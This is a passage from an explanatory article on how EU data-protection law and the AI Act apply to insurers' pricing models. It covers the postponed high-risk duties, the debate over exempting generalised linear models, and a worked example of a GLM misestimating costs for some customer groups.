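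The GDPR treats data about health, genetics, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation as special categories, which an insurer can process only under an exception such as explicit consent or a national law that serves a substantial public interest. Even then, the insurer may collect only what it needs for a stated purpose. Consent to underwriting doesn't automatically let an insurer use the same medical records to train a new model. Member states can add restrictions on health and genetic data, and EU rules also limit the use of old cancer diagnoses.

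The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. If such a decision uses health data, the insurer needs the customer's explicit consent or a law of the kind just described. The insurer must also protect the customer's interests, for instance by letting her ask for human review.

These limits make it harder to test for bias by ethnicity or disability. Sex is not a special category, so the GDPR's ordinary rules apply to it.

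A 2026 amendment to the AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, exceptionally allows providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided they have appropriate safeguards. The 2024 version of the Act contained a similar permission, which required providers to check first whether other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be enough, and to delete the sensitive data once they had corrected the bias.

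It isn't clear how far this permission extends to pricing. An insurer that uses data on ethnicity to calculate discrimination-free prices could plausibly say it is correcting bias. But if randomly altered answers would give a good enough estimate, a regulator could argue that collecting the true answers was not strictly necessary. The permission also doesn't oblige customers to answer.

### The new timetable

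The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

One reason was that the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the first standard, on quality management, came out that month and the others were still in preparation.

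Systems that insurers use before the December 2027 date don't have to comply unless their design changes significantly afterwards, so a pricing model could remain outside the rules for years. A customer who gets a high quote from such a model may have no right to an explanation under the AI Act, though she could still have one under the GDPR if a computer made the decision alone.

The exemption gives insurers a reason to introduce new models before the deadline and then leave them unchanged. The effect of updating a model is less clear. If an insurer re-estimates the surcharge for diabetes from newer claims and it falls from 75% to 70%, the design is arguably the same. Adding electronic health records to the model would be much easier to describe as a significant change.

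### Whether a GLM is an AI system

The new duties might not apply to GLMs, either because GLMs fall outside the Act's definition of an AI system or because they count as AI but qualify for an exception from the high-risk category.

The Act defines an AI system as one that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions. The German Association of Actuaries' *DAV Calls for Legal Clarification* (2026) argues that GLMs don't meet this definition. Experts choose the equation, the model doesn't change itself while in use, and anyone can trace how a fact affects the result. The association illustrates this with an invented formula for the expected number of motor claims, μ:

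log(μ) = −3.50 − 0.025 × age + 0.000045 × mileage + 0.18 × regional class + 0.14 × vehicle class

Each step up in regional class multiplies the expected number of claims by e<sup>0.18</sup>, or about 1.20, for every driver. In a life insurance model of the same form, a 75% surcharge for diabetes would appear as a coefficient of 0.56. The association contrasts the motor model with a neural network trained on the same data, in which the effect of age was irregular and could not be read from the equation.

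The argument about transparency is stronger than the one about adaptation. A neural network that sets premiums can also stay fixed until someone retrains it, and the Act says only that an AI system "may" adapt. GLMs also learn something from data, because past claims determine the size of each factor.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI gave linear and logistic regression as examples of methods that may fall outside the definition. Both are types of GLM, so the German actuaries reasonably ask for other GLMs to be treated the same way. It would be odd to exempt a logistic regression that predicts whether someone will die but not a Poisson regression that predicts the number of deaths in a group.

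Actuarial associations interpret these guidelines differently. In *The AAE supports EIOPA's call* (2026), the Actuarial Association of Europe takes them to mean that GLMs already fall outside the definition. The German association sees a grey area, because the guidelines are not binding and call for a case-by-case assessment. Its reading is more cautious and probably more accurate.

### EIOPA's request for an exception

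In April 2026, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EU's insurance supervisor, asked for a change to the AI Act. Its proposed text, quoted in *EIOPA – proposte di modifica all'AI Act* (Faccendini, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2026), would exempt systems "relying solely on generalised linear models" or generalised additive models under human supervision. The additive models are similar to the linear ones but let the effect of a fact such as age follow a flexible curve.

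EIOPA argued that these models are transparent and don't pose the risks that justify the extra duties. MLex's *Insurers seek to exclude their risk-assessment models from EU's AI Act* (2026) adds that EIOPA considers GLMs non-autonomous and says insurers have used them since the 1980s. EIOPA also thought that treating them like more complex models would defeat the Omnibus's aim of simplifying the law.

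The Actuarial Association of Europe supported the proposal and argued that a broad rule would divert supervisors from newer and less familiar systems. The German actuaries added that the same duties for all models would weaken insurers' incentive to choose transparent ones. They also cited similar views from the European Central Bank and BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor. In July, according to Hadjistyllis, European actuaries asked the Commission for a wider exemption that would also cover mortality tables and Cox models, a common type of survival model.

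The Omnibus seems to have passed without EIOPA's exception. On 10 July, two days after the date of the new regulation, EIOPA sent the Commission another letter, *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026).

The insurance section of the Commission's May draft doesn't mention GLMs. Its example of a system that relies on mortality tables suggests that a system can be high-risk even if it uses a traditional method. But the Commission assumes in this example that the system is AI, so the example doesn't resolve the dispute. The Commission does not appear to have adopted final guidelines as of early December 2026.

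### The same surcharge from two kinds of model

The main objection to an exception is that a premium affects the customer in the same way whatever kind of model produced it. If a GLM and a neural network both raise the estimate of a diabetic's expected claim from €400 to €700, she is equally likely to be unable to afford the insurance with either model. The Act's stated reasons for regulating these systems include financial exclusion and discrimination, and a GLM can cause both. The earlier surgery example showed that even a simple model can make inferences about sex.

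A transparent model can also be wrong in ways that harm particular people. Suppose an insurer's customers fall into four equally large groups, with or without diabetes and with or without a certain operation, and the operation raises costs only for diabetics. A GLM with one factor for diabetes and one for the operation can't represent this.

| Customer | Actual yearly cost | GLM's estimate |
|---|---|---|
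| No diabetes, no operation | €400 | €333 |
| No diabetes, operation | €400 | €467 |
| Diabetes, no operation | €600 | €667 |
| Diabetes and operation | €1,000 | €933 |

The estimates come from multiplying €333 by 2 for diabetes and by 1.4 for an operation. They match total claims exactly, but people with only one of the two conditions pay €67 too much. A neural network with enough data could learn the right pattern and price all four groups correctly.

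Defenders of GLMs can reply that an actuary who sees the factor of 1.4 can question it, compare it with claims and add a separate term for diabetics who have had an operation. The same mistake would be harder to find in a neural network. They can also point out that insurance supervisors already require insurers to validate their models. But Solvency II, the main EU framework for that supervision, mainly addresses whether insurers can pay claims, and a solvent insurer can still overcharge a small group.

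EIOPA's case is therefore stronger for some duties than for others. GLMs take less work to document and oversee, so lighter requirements there would make sense. The bias check, the impact assessment and the right to an explanation concern what happens to customers, so they are still needed even when the formula is readable. Excluding GLMs from the definition of AI altogether would also prevent insurers from using the Act's special permission to process sensitive data when testing these models for bias.

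An exception would also have to deal with models that combine both methods. An insurer could buy a mortality score from a company that uses a neural network and enter it in a GLM as a single factor. The final equation would be easy to read, but nobody could tell from it why an applicant's score was high. EIOPA's word "solely" might exclude such a system from the exception. The Commission's draft also generally treats linked AI components as one system when their joint output influences a decision about a person.
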